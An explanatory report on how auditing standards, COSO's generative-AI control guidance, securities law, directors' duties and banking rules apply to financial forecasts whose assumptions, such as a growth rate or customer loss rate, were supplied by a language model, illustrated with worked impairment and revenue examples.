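|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125.0m | $25.0m |
| 2% | $142.9m | $7.1m |
| 2.33% | $150.0m | None |
| 3% | $166.7m | None |

If a language model gives an analyst a long-term growth rate of 3% instead of 2%, a $7.1m impairment disappears. That impairment is more than half of the $12.0m operating profit in the budget, and raising the rate by a third of a percentage point would be enough to remove it.

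An invented loss rate can have the same effect even when the growth rate is sound. The 6% loss rate described earlier added $3.8m to forecast operating profit. If $3m of that remained after tax, next year's cash flow would be $13m, and the unit would be worth $185.7m at 2% growth. A back-test would show the error in the loss rate within a year or two, but no single year's results can show that a perpetual growth rate was wrong.

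### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components, including risk assessment and monitoring, and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies that framework to language models and similar systems.

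The guidance groups AI tools by what they do, since product names change quickly. One of its eight "capability types" is "judgment, forecasting, and insight generation". COSO recommends treating any generated output as a claim that needs evidence, and it asks for four things in particular from companies that generate forecasts:

- Qualified people should review every material output, meaning one large enough to affect a decision. For the 3% growth rate, that means someone who understands business valuation and did not write the prompt.
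- Material outputs should have citations.
- The company should record contrary information when reviewers disagree. If the sales head thinks the market is nearly saturated, that belongs in the file next to the 3%.
- The company should regularly compare forecasts with results and investigate large differences.

COSO also recommends "challenger" models, which produce a second forecast for comparison, and decision memos that state the sources, the model version and known limitations. In one of its examples, a finance team generates cash-flow scenarios, one of which uses payment terms from an outdated customer contract. The company fixes this by requiring every forecast to take its payment terms from a current, checked set of contracts. A reviewer looking only at the cash-flow total would probably have missed the error.

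One of COSO's weaker suggestions is to measure forecast quality by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a share of the actual figure. If a company applies it to annual revenue, it will have only a few budgets to check, which, as described earlier, are too few to reveal an invented loss rate. The measure also ignores the direction of the misses, so it would not show that every forecast was too optimistic.

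COSO also lists comparison between models as a check, along with human review and comparison with a fixed calculation. Comparing two models can miss an error if both make the same wrong assumption. COSO reports no tests of how much any of these checks reduces errors.

### Relying on the output or checking it

Under COSO's working definition for controls over financial reporting, a company relies on AI when management uses AI output as part of its evidence that a control is well designed or works. In COSO's example, a system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries after looking only at the system's output is relying on it. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, the company is not relying on the AI.

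When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to keep the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. That evidence includes the prompt, configuration and model version, the reasons for choosing a sample, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions. A company can keep less evidence if it does not rely on the AI.

In the impairment test, whether the company relies on AI for its control depends on how it checks the growth rate. If a reviewer approves 3% because a second model described it as reasonable, the control relies on AI. It does not if the reviewer works out a rate from customer records and a published inflation forecast and documents the comparison, even though a model proposed the 3%.

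This seems a sensible place to draw the line, but a company could easily end up on the wrong side of it. A reviewer who recalculates $10m ÷ (9% − 3%) and gets $166.7m has in a sense repeated the work, but has checked only the arithmetic.

The guidance is not law. COSO describes it as general information, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating it as an extension of the 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook." It will probably still carry weight, because auditors who already work with the 2013 framework may use the new guidance as a checklist. Deloitte calls that framework the most commonly used one for evaluating controls over financial reporting. The framework also covers a company's operations, so a finance team can apply the guidance to unaudited budgets.

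### How auditors test an estimate

Once the growth rate supports a figure in the accounts, the auditor has to test it. In most countries outside the United States, auditors use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The relevant one is *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. For companies listed in the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the audit rules, and its standard on estimates is *AS 2501*.

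Both standards allow the auditor to use one or more of three approaches:

1. Test how the company made the estimate.
2. Make an independent estimate and compare the two.
3. Look at what happened after the date of the estimate.

**Testing the company's process** means examining the method, the data and the significant assumptions. In the impairment example, the method is the formula, the data include the customer and billing records behind the $10m, and the assumptions include the 9% and the 3%. The PCAOB counts an assumption as significant if, for example, a small change in it can change the estimate a lot, it is open to manipulation or bias, or it rests on unobservable data. The growth rate meets all three criteria.

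The auditor then has to evaluate whether the company has "a reasonable basis" for the assumption. A language model's suggestion would hardly be enough on its own. If the company chose from a range, it also needs a reasonable basis for the choice. An analyst who ran a prompt ten times, got rates from 2% to 3% and used the highest would have to explain why.

The PCAOB also requires the auditor to consider significant assumptions in combination and to compare them with the company's history, its strategy and market information. This could expose a problem with the 3% growth rate that would not show up if the rate were checked alone. The company's three-year plan assumes 1,500 new customers a year, a 10% loss rate and no price increase. On those assumptions the customer base can never grow beyond 15,000, because at that size the company would lose 1,500 customers a year, as many as it wins. Growth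 of 3% forever would therefore require prices to keep rising or the sales team to win more customers each year, and the plan assumes neither. A model asked only for a growth rate could not detect this conflict because it would not have the plan's figures.

**Making an independent estimate** can give a mixed result. Suppose the auditor concludes that long-term growth of 1.5% to 2.5% is reasonable, which puts the value between $133.3m and $153.8m. The company's $166.7m is well above that range, but the carrying amount of $150m is within it, so the range alone does not show that the company should have recorded an impairment. The auditor could reasonably object to the 3% growth assumption, and to any note in the accounts that relies on it, while accepting the balance sheet.

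The PCAOB requires the auditor's range to include only reasonable outcomes and to be supported by enough evidence, so an auditor can't widen the range just to cover the company's figure. But the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors can anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them.

**Using later events** works well for some generated assumptions and badly for others. The subscription company's contracts renew on January 1. If its financial year ends on December 31 and the auditor signs in March, the auditor can compare a forecast of 600 lost customers with the actual figure of 1,000. The PCAOB accepts later events as evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. Customers who gave notice in December count, but those who leave after a competitor's price cut in February may not. Three months of later events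 provide almost no evidence about a perpetual growth rate.

An auditor also has to consider how the company dealt with uncertainty, which matters when a model has produced a single figure with no range. In IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised) — Three Testing Approaches*, a flowchart for auditors, the auditor asks management to do more if its steps to address uncertainty are inadequate. If the response still falls short, the auditor develops an independent figure or range where practicable. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor needs to understand how management analyzed the effect of changing its assumptions for the estimates most critical to the accounts. In this case, that analysis would be something like the table of growth rates above.

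The IAASB is reviewing how well ISA 540 works. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), survey respondents thought the standard had strengthened audits of estimates. They still had trouble applying it in proportion to the risk, comparing earlier estimates with outcomes, and developing the auditor's own ranges. In October the board was considering extra guidance and narrow amendments, and it planned to discuss recommendations in December.

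### What counts as evidence

Auditors also need evidence for the numbers that go into an estimate. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* has separate requirements for information the company produced and for electronic information it received from outside.

The auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of information produced by the company, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor also has to decide whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. ISA 500, the current international standard on audit evidence, has similar requirements. Testing a list of 10,000 customers is straightforward because the auditor can compare it with contracts and payments. If an agent's query left out the 300 customers with overdue invoices, a completeness test should find them.

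These rules are harder to apply to a growth rate generated by a language model. The rate should probably be treated as information produced by the company, since an employee chose the tool and wrote the prompt. But the auditor can't test its accuracy, because no record holds the correct growth rate for the next fifty years. The auditor can check that the model copied a figure correctly from a source, but has to judge anything else it generated as an assumption.

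The rules on outside information become relevant if the model searched the web, for example if it read a market report and wrote that analysts expect 3%. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 requires the auditor to understand where the company got the information and how the company processed it. The auditor then tests either whether the company changed the information or the controls over receiving and handling it. A model's summary heavily alters the report, so the company would do better to give the auditor the original.

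Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and original documents are more reliable than converted ones. Answers from company staff are not enough on their own to support a conclusion about whether a control works. These paragraphs do not cover a model's explanation of its own figure, but such explanations often leave out what influenced the answer, so it would be strange to give them more weight than an employee's.

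According to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, paragraph .10A applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so companies that report by calendar year will first come under it in their 2026 accounts. The audit profession found the paragraph hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), which represents US audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB that oral discussions with PCAOB staff were not enough and asked for written guidance or targeted amendments. In September the PCAOB (2025) replied with a policy statement that describes the requirements as principles-based and scalable according to risk, and its staff published worked examples in October.

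In August 2026, the IAASB published drafts of a new ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, and of two related standards. The drafts change the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. In its announcement, the IAASB (2026) explains that it chose principles over rules for particular technologies because technology changes so fast. Comments are due by December 15, 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final versions. Auditors will use the existing standards until the new ones take effect.

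### Reports on the forecast itself

A company can also hire an accountant to report on a forecast, usually because a lender or investor wants reassurance. Auditors call forecasts and projections prospective financial information. A forecast is based on what management expects to happen, while a projection includes hypothetical assumptions, such as a new product that may never launch.

Under ISAE 3400, the international standard for examining prospective financial information, accountants give only limited assurance on the assumptions. In a sample report in *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023), the accountant writes of the assumptions that "nothing has come to our attention" and warns that the projection may not suit any purpose other than the intended one. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, also permits only limited assurance on the assumptions.

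The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) covers accountants' work on financial forecasts in its standard AT-C 305. As summarized in *AT-C 305 Prospective Financial Information*, the standard applies to two kinds of engagement. In an examination, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specific checks and reports the findings without an overall opinion.

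The second kind of engagement could suit a generated forecast well. The subscription company's lender might ask an accountant to trace each of the five inputs to a company record, or to report that no record exists. The accountant would find within minutes that the 6% loss rate has no record. Thomson Reuters, which publishes guides for accountants, notes that the procedures can develop during the engagement, as long as the client agrees to them before the accountant issues the report. This would let the accountant add procedures if the first checks turned up an input that nobody had expected a model to supply.

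The PCAOB's *AT Section 301*, an older standard on forecasts and projections, generally does not apply to an ordinary budget that the company doesn't expect an outside party to use. One of its principles still fits language models well. An accountant may gather information, choose assumptions and prepare a financial analysis for a client, but may not call the result a forecast. The analysis can become the basis for a forecast if the client reviews and adopts the assumptions. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's figure is only a suggestion until someone in management accepts it, when it becomes management's own assumption.

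ISAE 3400 remains in force, and the IAASB's October 2026 project list does not include a revision. The AICPA is revising its basic attestation standards and has proposed matching changes to AT-C 305. The accounting firm RSM agreed with the proposal overall and asked for small wording changes.

### What standard-setters have said about AI

Most of the standards that matter for a generated forecast were written before companies used language models, and they apply because their terms are general enough to cover any assumption. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

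| Document | Status | How it covers generated output |
|---|---|---|
| COSO guidance | Published February 2026, voluntary | Directly, including forecasts |
| ISA 540 (Revised) | In force, under review | By its general terms |
| AS 2501 | In force | By its general terms |
| AS 1105 | In force, with paragraph .10A new for 2026 accounts | By its general terms |
| ISA 500 | In force, with a draft replacement out for comment | By its general terms |
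| ISAE 3400 | In force | By its general terms |
| AT-C 305 | In force, with changes proposed | By its general terms |
| FRC guidance | Published March 2026 | Directly, but only for auditors' own tools |

The last row refers to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. The FRC describes its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance addresses the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms, and does not cover how auditors should examine a forecast that a client generated.

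The FRC identifies three risks from an auditor's AI tool: the output may contain errors such as fabricated information or faulty reasoning, the auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards. It also recognizes the danger of automation bias when a person decides whether an agent should continue its work.

The guidance is relevant to the impairment test if the auditor uses a language model to form the independent estimate, since that model may give the same unfounded 3% as the company's. The FRC suggests combining different models because their abilities and biases differ, which should help somewhat. The PCAOB's rule is more useful here because it requires auditors to have a reasonable basis for any assumption they supply, so the auditor's 3% has to meet the same standard as the company's.

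The FRC accepts that a procedure with a higher risk of faulty output can be appropriate if it reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives do. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the professional body ICAEW, recommends that auditors begin with the worked examples because the guidance takes time to digest.

The IAASB has also concentrated on the tools auditors use. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) summarizes discussions with 243 participants from across the profession and beyond, who thought the existing quality standards were sound but needed more practical explanation. The board is now preparing four non-binding guides on AI-enabled tools and aims to approve all of them by June 2027.

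The PCAOB's recent amendments cover technology more broadly. According to PCAOB's *What Was Changed*, they clarify how auditors should design procedures that use technology-based tools to analyze electronic information. They would apply to an auditor who uses software to compare all 10,000 customer records with payments, but they offer little help in deciding whether a growth rate generated by a language model is reasonable.

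A finance chief looking for an official document about forecasts generated by language models will find little beyond COSO's voluntary guidance. Auditing standards still apply to a forecast when it supports a figure in the accounts, and an auditor can reject an assumption that nobody can support without a special rule on AI.

### Whether the documentation is worth the cost

COSO wants companies to keep enough documentation to show what they evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but not so much that it undermines efficiency. It describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". Documenting every generated figure could use up the time that finance teams adopt language models to save, and finance chiefs already report spending about a quarter of their day checking AI output.

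Whether a company can achieve that depends mainly on how many figures it documents. Suppose the subscription company updates its forecast every month, a language model saves 20 hours of work each time, and staff time costs $100 an hour. These figures are invented, but the comparison would be similar for other plausible values:

| | Five main drivers | All 300 inputs of an agent-built forecast |
|---|---|---|
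| Time to document and check each | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time per forecast | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost per year | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of time saved per year | $24,000 | $24,000 |

Documenting the five drivers takes an eighth of what the model saves, while documenting all 300 inputs takes two and a half times what it saves. Most of those inputs could be wrong without affecting any decision.

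The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on how often a bad assumption would go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the invented 6% loss rate led the company to borrow $47.5m and breach its debt cap. If the lender charged 0.5% of the loan to waive the breach, the fee would be about $237,500. Spending $3,000 a year would be worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of that breach by about 1.3 percentage points. The $60,000 version would need to cut it by about 25 points, which is hard to believe.

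So the objection is a good reason not to document everything, but the few assumptions that decide the result still need documentation. A sensitivity analysis identifies them. In the impairment test, raising the growth rate by a third of a percentage point removes the loss, so the growth rate needs a source and a named reviewer, while a generated estimate of next year's office stationery costs does not.

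Keeping records also takes less work than it used to. Software can save prompts, outputs and model versions automatically, and COSO expects AI to help with documentation and checking that would otherwise be impractical. Automatic logs don't save the reviewer much time, though, because a person still has to decide whether the 3% figure is reasonable.

COSO advises companies to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. Sometimes it is better not to generate a figure at all. An analyst can find a published long-term growth or inflation forecast in a few minutes, with an author, a date and a method. Asking a model for the same number saves almost no time and leaves the company with more to explain.

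Light documentation is reasonable for scenarios that a team explores and discards, but a company doesn't always know in advance which forecasts will matter later. A budget approved in December may become the basis of an impairment test the following winter, after the analyst has left and the vendor has replaced the model. Saving the main drivers and their sources at approval takes a couple of hours. Reconstructing them for an auditor a year later may take much longer, and if the company can't reconstruct them, it may have to redo the estimate. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient, which would also keep the company from documenting things the auditors never intended to examine.

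## What the law and regulators say about generated projections

Auditors test forecasts that support figures in the accounts. Securities law, contracts and directors' duties govern forecasts that a company publishes or its board relies on to borrow. Most of these rules predate language models and apply to generated forecasts as they do to any others. Bank regulators also write detailed guidance on models, but the recent US guidance on generative AI has no legal force.

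### Published forecasts in the United States

Suppose the subscription company is listed and tells investors to expect revenue of $130.8m next year, the figure based on the invented 6% customer loss rate. The actual loss rate is 10%, revenue comes in at $126.0m, operating profit is about a quarter below forecast, and the share price falls.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out its policy on projections in Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K, part of its disclosure rules. The law firm WilmerHale reproduces the text, as amended in January 2024, in *SEC Updates Guidance on Use of Projections in SEC Filings*. Management may publish its good-faith assessment of future performance but must have a reasonable basis for it. A history of operations can help provide that basis, although the SEC doesn't always require one, and an outside review can add support.

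The $130.8m figure would probably fail this test. The company's own records show customer loss rates of 12% and 10%, and no document contains the 6% rate. The model produced that rate, which explains how it got into the workbook but gives no reason to expect 6% of customers to leave.

A company can use a model to produce a projection, but it needs a basis for the figure on the day of publication. If the model had proposed 9% and an analyst had checked that against the cancellation notices already received, the notices would be the basis. Nobody would sue over a 6% guess that happened to come true, but it would still have had no basis when it was published.

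Other parts of Item 10(b) affect how the company presents the forecast:

- A revenue projection is generally misleading without a measure of income, such as net income or earnings per share. The invented rate would therefore distort at least two published figures.
- Management should give the most probable amount or the most reasonable range, and the range should not be so wide that it means nothing. It may also publish several projections with different assumptions, which would suit a company that wants to show a recession case.
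- If a projection builds on past results, the company should show those results at least as prominently. Investors would see this year's $120.0m, but not necessarily this year's loss rate.
- The company should clearly distinguish projected measures that build on its own history from those that don't. It can't do this reliably without knowing where its assumptions came from.

Item 10(b) is a statement of policy, but Rule 175 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) is binding and contains the same test. Under the rule, a projection in an SEC filing does not count as fraudulent unless a challenger proves that the company made it "without a reasonable basis" or disclosed it other than in good faith. A company with no record of where the 6% came from would have little to say in its defense, but an outside investor may never learn that the record is missing.

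Smaller companies that raise money under state law can also need a reasonable basis for their projections. Washington DFI's *Projections*, a policy statement from Washington State's securities regulator, generally follows the SEC's position and treats a history of operations as one source of that basis. A start-up has little operating history, so it is more likely to ask a language model for the missing assumptions and would have more difficulty defending them.

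### The safe harbor and the number nobody checked

Congress gave listed companies a stronger defense against investors' suits in 1995, known as the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private suit if its statement was immaterial or if either of these conditions holds:

1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make results differ.
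2. The investor fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) also treats these as alternatives, so a company needs only one of them. The safe harbor covers stated assumptions too, such as a loss rate for next year.

If the company warned that "more customers may cancel than we expect", the first condition might protect the forecast because the warning described exactly what went wrong, even though nobody could say where the 6% came from. Some courts don't consider what the officer knew if the warning is good enough. But a warning can fail if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2015, a federal appeals court found warnings by the electronics company Harman inadequate for this reason. A company that warned cancellations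 "could reach 10%" when they were already at 10% would face the same argument.

The second condition protects a finance chief who believed the 6% figure. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes *Advanta*, a 1999 appeals ruling in which investors lost because they did not specifically allege that the speaker knew the statements were false. Carelessness is not enough to remove the protection. On this point, a finance chief who never opens the billing report is therefore safer than one who reads it and publishes the forecast anyway. This is a poor incentive, because the main danger is a figure that nobody has checked.

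Investors would also struggle to obtain the prompt and the model's answer, because both are in the company's files and the court must pause most discovery (the exchange of documents before trial) while it considers a company's motion for summary judgment based on the safe harbor.

The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still act. In 2018 the SEC fined the pharmacy chain Walgreens $34.5m for reaffirming a profit goal after internal forecasts showed a much higher risk of missing it. The SEC brought that case under a provision that requires only negligence, not knowledge.

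The safe harbor also excludes some documents, including those for initial public offerings and takeover bids by tender offer, and financial statements prepared under US accounting rules. If a company uses an invented growth rate to support the goodwill figure in its accounts, the safe harbor doesn't protect that figure. Venable notes that a separate court doctrine, "bespeaks caution", can protect forecasts accompanied by suitable warnings.

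Finally, statements of present fact are not forecasts. "We assume that 6% of customers will leave next year" is forward-looking, but "our customers leave at 6% a year" is a statement about the present, and a false one if the model invented the figure. The law firm Akerman warns that joining a present fact to a projection in a single sentence risks liability in many federal courts of appeals, though the courts don't all agree. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), as FindLaw describes it, an appeals court protected a mixture of historical facts and forecasts read as a whole. Still, an invented figure becomes riskier when the company uses it to explain the forecast, and commentary written by a model can easily include such an explanation.

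### What investors have sued over so far

There seems to be no reported securities suit over a forecast that a language model produced. The existing AI cases mostly concern what companies said about their AI. Cooley (2026) counted seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

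Some of these suits raise the question of whether a company had a reasonable basis for its statements. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes a claim that Apple advertised AI features with no working prototype and no reasonable basis for believing it could deliver them. An investor could make the same kind of allegation about revenue guidance.

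Courts have decided AI cases under ordinary securities law. Alston & Bird (2025) reports that a California court dismissed claims against the electronics company Vicor because its statements about an expected customer agreement were forward-looking and expressed as expectations. According to the National Law Review, another court dismissed a suit against a software-subscription company, partly because its financial projections were forward-looking statements. These rulings suggest that generated forecasts would get the same protection, but neither court had to consider a company that couldn't explain its own forecast.

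As with internal budgets, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because investors would mistake the shortfall for an ordinary missed forecast.

### Australia and the UK

Under Australia's Corporations Act, a statement about the future in a fundraising document counts as misleading if the person making it lacked reasonable grounds. In its Regulatory Guide 170 on prospective financial information, the securities regulator, ASIC, says that hypothetical assumptions are not reasonable grounds. It gives an independent expert's report as an example of evidence that reasonable grounds exist.

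For misleading conduct in financial services generally, the ASIC Act presumes that a person had no reasonable grounds for a statement about the future unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. In a case under that provision, the subscription company would have to produce evidence for its 6% figure, and without an audit trail it probably couldn't. The finance chief's sincere belief would not be enough, although it might defeat a private suit in the US.

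Australian companies may also have to correct a forecast. In 2019 the Federal Court found that the retailer Myer had broken its disclosure duties by leaving a profit forecast uncorrected after its internal estimates fell. If the subscription company's monthly renewals showed a 10% loss rate in the first month, failing to correct the $130.8m forecast could be a separate breach. The US safe harbor imposes no duty to update, though Rule 175 does cover forecasts that a company reaffirms.

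When someone bids for a company covered by the UK Takeover Code, Rule 28 requires the company to compile any profit forecast properly and state its assumptions, and the directors take responsibility for it. If the company publishes the forecast during the bid, it usually also needs reports from accountants and its financial advisers. An invented loss rate would be unlikely to get through this process, because an accountant would ask for its source before signing.

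The Code gives stronger protection than the other rules described here, because outsiders examine the forecast before shareholders act on it. But it covers only a small share of forecasts, and no company could afford to repeat the process for every monthly update.

### Forecasts given to lenders

If the subscription company is private, securities law will rarely affect its budget. Its lender will still receive a copy, though, and borrowers often promise in loan agreements that they prepared their projections in good faith from assumptions they believed were reasonable at the time.

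This promise usually concerns what the borrower believed, so an honest finance chief who trusted the 6% might not have broken it. That defense is weaker if the finance chief also had the billing report. A lender that wants more certainty can, without any new law, ask for the past two years' loss rates next to the forecast one, which would make the 6% stand out immediately.

### When directors may rely on a forecast

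Directors can't recalculate every figure they receive, so company law lets them rely on the work of others. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely on other people the company selected with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within those people's professional or expert competence.

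Directors who approve a $47.5m loan based on the finance chief's three-year plan are relying on an officer's report. That is probably still true if a model supplied the loss rate, provided they had no reason to doubt the report. Their position is weaker if they also had the billing report showing a 10% rate, because ignoring contrary evidence makes it harder to call their reliance good faith.

Section 141(e) would not offer much help to a director who asks a chatbot for a revenue forecast and relies on the answer in a vote. A chatbot is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and the rest of the provision refers to a "person" with professional or expert competence. The director could argue that the software vendor is that person, but the vendor never studied the company, and its terms of service probably disclaim responsibility for the output. The director might still escape liability,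 because courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions.

The best-known Delaware case on unsupported numbers is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Directors of the transport company Trans Union approved a sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The $55 came from calculations of whether a buyout could be financed, not from a valuation of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the presentation did not qualify as a report directors could rely on and that they had not informed themselves adequately. A board that doesn't ask what a generated $130.8m is based on is in a similar position.

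Delaware changed its law to let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have done so. Their directors therefore have more reason to fear embarrassment or replacement than paying damages themselves.

Australian directors also have a statutory defense for relying on others, but only if they do so in good faith and after making their own assessment of the information. In the *Centro* case (2011), the Federal Court found that directors had broken their duties by approving accounts that wrongly showed about A$1.5bn of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and the auditors had missed the error, but the directors knew enough about the debt to notice it. The same reasoning could apply to a board that had seen a 10% loss rate in last year's papers and then approved a plan that assumed 6%.

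Boards could also record why they relied on a forecast. US rules already require something similar in mergers with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy a business. Under Item 1609 in the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must explain why its board still relies on any projections in the merger documents that no longer reflect the board's views.

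### The US banking guidance that leaves out generative AI

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued formal guidance on model risk management as SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12. Model risk management means keeping an inventory of models, validating them and monitoring them to prevent losses from errors. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the cover letter for its version, SR 26-2.

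The OCC's new *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, narrows the definition of a model to a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. Simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, doesn't count, and generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Together, these exclusions leave some forecasts outside the guidance. Suppose a bank forecasts its deposits in a spreadsheet and asks a language model what share of customers will move their savings elsewhere. The model produces a made-up figure of 6%. The spreadsheet is simple arithmetic and the language model is generative AI, so the guidance covers neither. It would probably cover a traditional machine-learning program that predicted the same rate from customer records.

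Even for models in scope, the guidance has limited force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in assets, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes the agencies as having "required" validation of vendors' models, which is too strong because the guidance has no prescriptive requirements. Its summary is still a useful description of good practice, in which models are generally validated before first use, with rigor proportionate to their complexity and importance.

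The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had not yet issued it on July 9, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since.

### The OCC's examiner framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework that covers generative and agentic AI and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" (SI) is now the government's official term for what US law previously called artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order, so the term includes ordinary chatbots. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of SI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

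The framework has 16 components and describes what examiners may consider when a bank uses SI. It recommends judging a use by its consequences, the system's authority and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that helps with internal drafting.

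This is a sensible principle, but a bank could easily misapply it to forecasts. Using a language model to draft a budget looks like internal drafting assistance, but the consequences are much larger if the board then uses that budget to decide how much to lend. The bank has to classify the forecast by the decision that depends on it, which may not be clear when an analyst starts using the model.

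Several components bear on an invented assumption. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as follows:

- **Model risk.** Some model risk management principles may be useful for SI. A bank can adapt how often and how independently it checks a system to the system's consequences, its rate of change, its varying answers and its reliance on outside vendors. This suits language models better than a single validation before first use, because a vendor may change the model the following month.
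- **Testing.** The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is.
- **Documentation.** Before deployment and after a major change, a bank may record what a system is for, what data it can access and when a person must review its work. The OCC also lists "Documentation & Auditability" among the components that provide evidence that controls work.
- **Data.** A bank may consider the new data that a system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, and how long to keep it.

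A bank that followed all of this for its deposit forecast would have most of what it needs to trace the 6% figure. But the framework uses "may" throughout, and Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations. It will influence banks mainly through the questions that examiners ask.

State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

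Forecasts do not seem to be a top priority for supervisors. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US regulators have been asking banks about Chinese technology, AI agents in cyber defense and whether banks can control autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These priorities are reasonable because a rogue agent can do damage much faster than a bad budget, in hours rather than months.

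### Banking rules in the UK, the EU and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Their definition of a model is broader than the new American one because it includes models with qualitative inputs or outputs, and they do not exclude generative AI. They would probably cover a language model that supplied a bank's deposit assumption. The principles are expectations, not rules, but each bank has to make a named senior manager accountable for them.

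The EU's AI Act is binding, but its list of high-risk uses mostly covers effects on individuals. The list includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not forecasting a company's revenue. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers machine learning, but only in models that set capital requirements. A generated budget would generally fall outside both the high-risk list and the guide.

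The AI risk guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 come closest to addressing generated projections directly. They would apply to all financial institutions, including those that use generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters and apply controls accordingly. The guidelines would cover the invented 6% if the bank had listed its forecasting tool in the inventory, but it might not list a chatbot that one analyst uses.

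### Which rules bind whom

| Rule | Applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US fraud law, with Rule 175 and the 1995 safe harbor | Companies with public investors | Binding |
| Item 10(b) of Regulation S-K | Companies that file with the SEC | SEC policy |
| Australian reasonable-grounds rules | Companies raising money or promoting financial products | Binding |
| UK Takeover Code | Companies involved in a bid | Binding |
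| Directors' duties | Almost every company | Binding |
| Promises in loan agreements | Borrowers that sign them | Contract |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Mostly large US banks | Guidance |
| OCC framework and state guide | Bank examiners | Guidance |
| UK model risk principles | Banks with approved capital models | Supervisory expectation |
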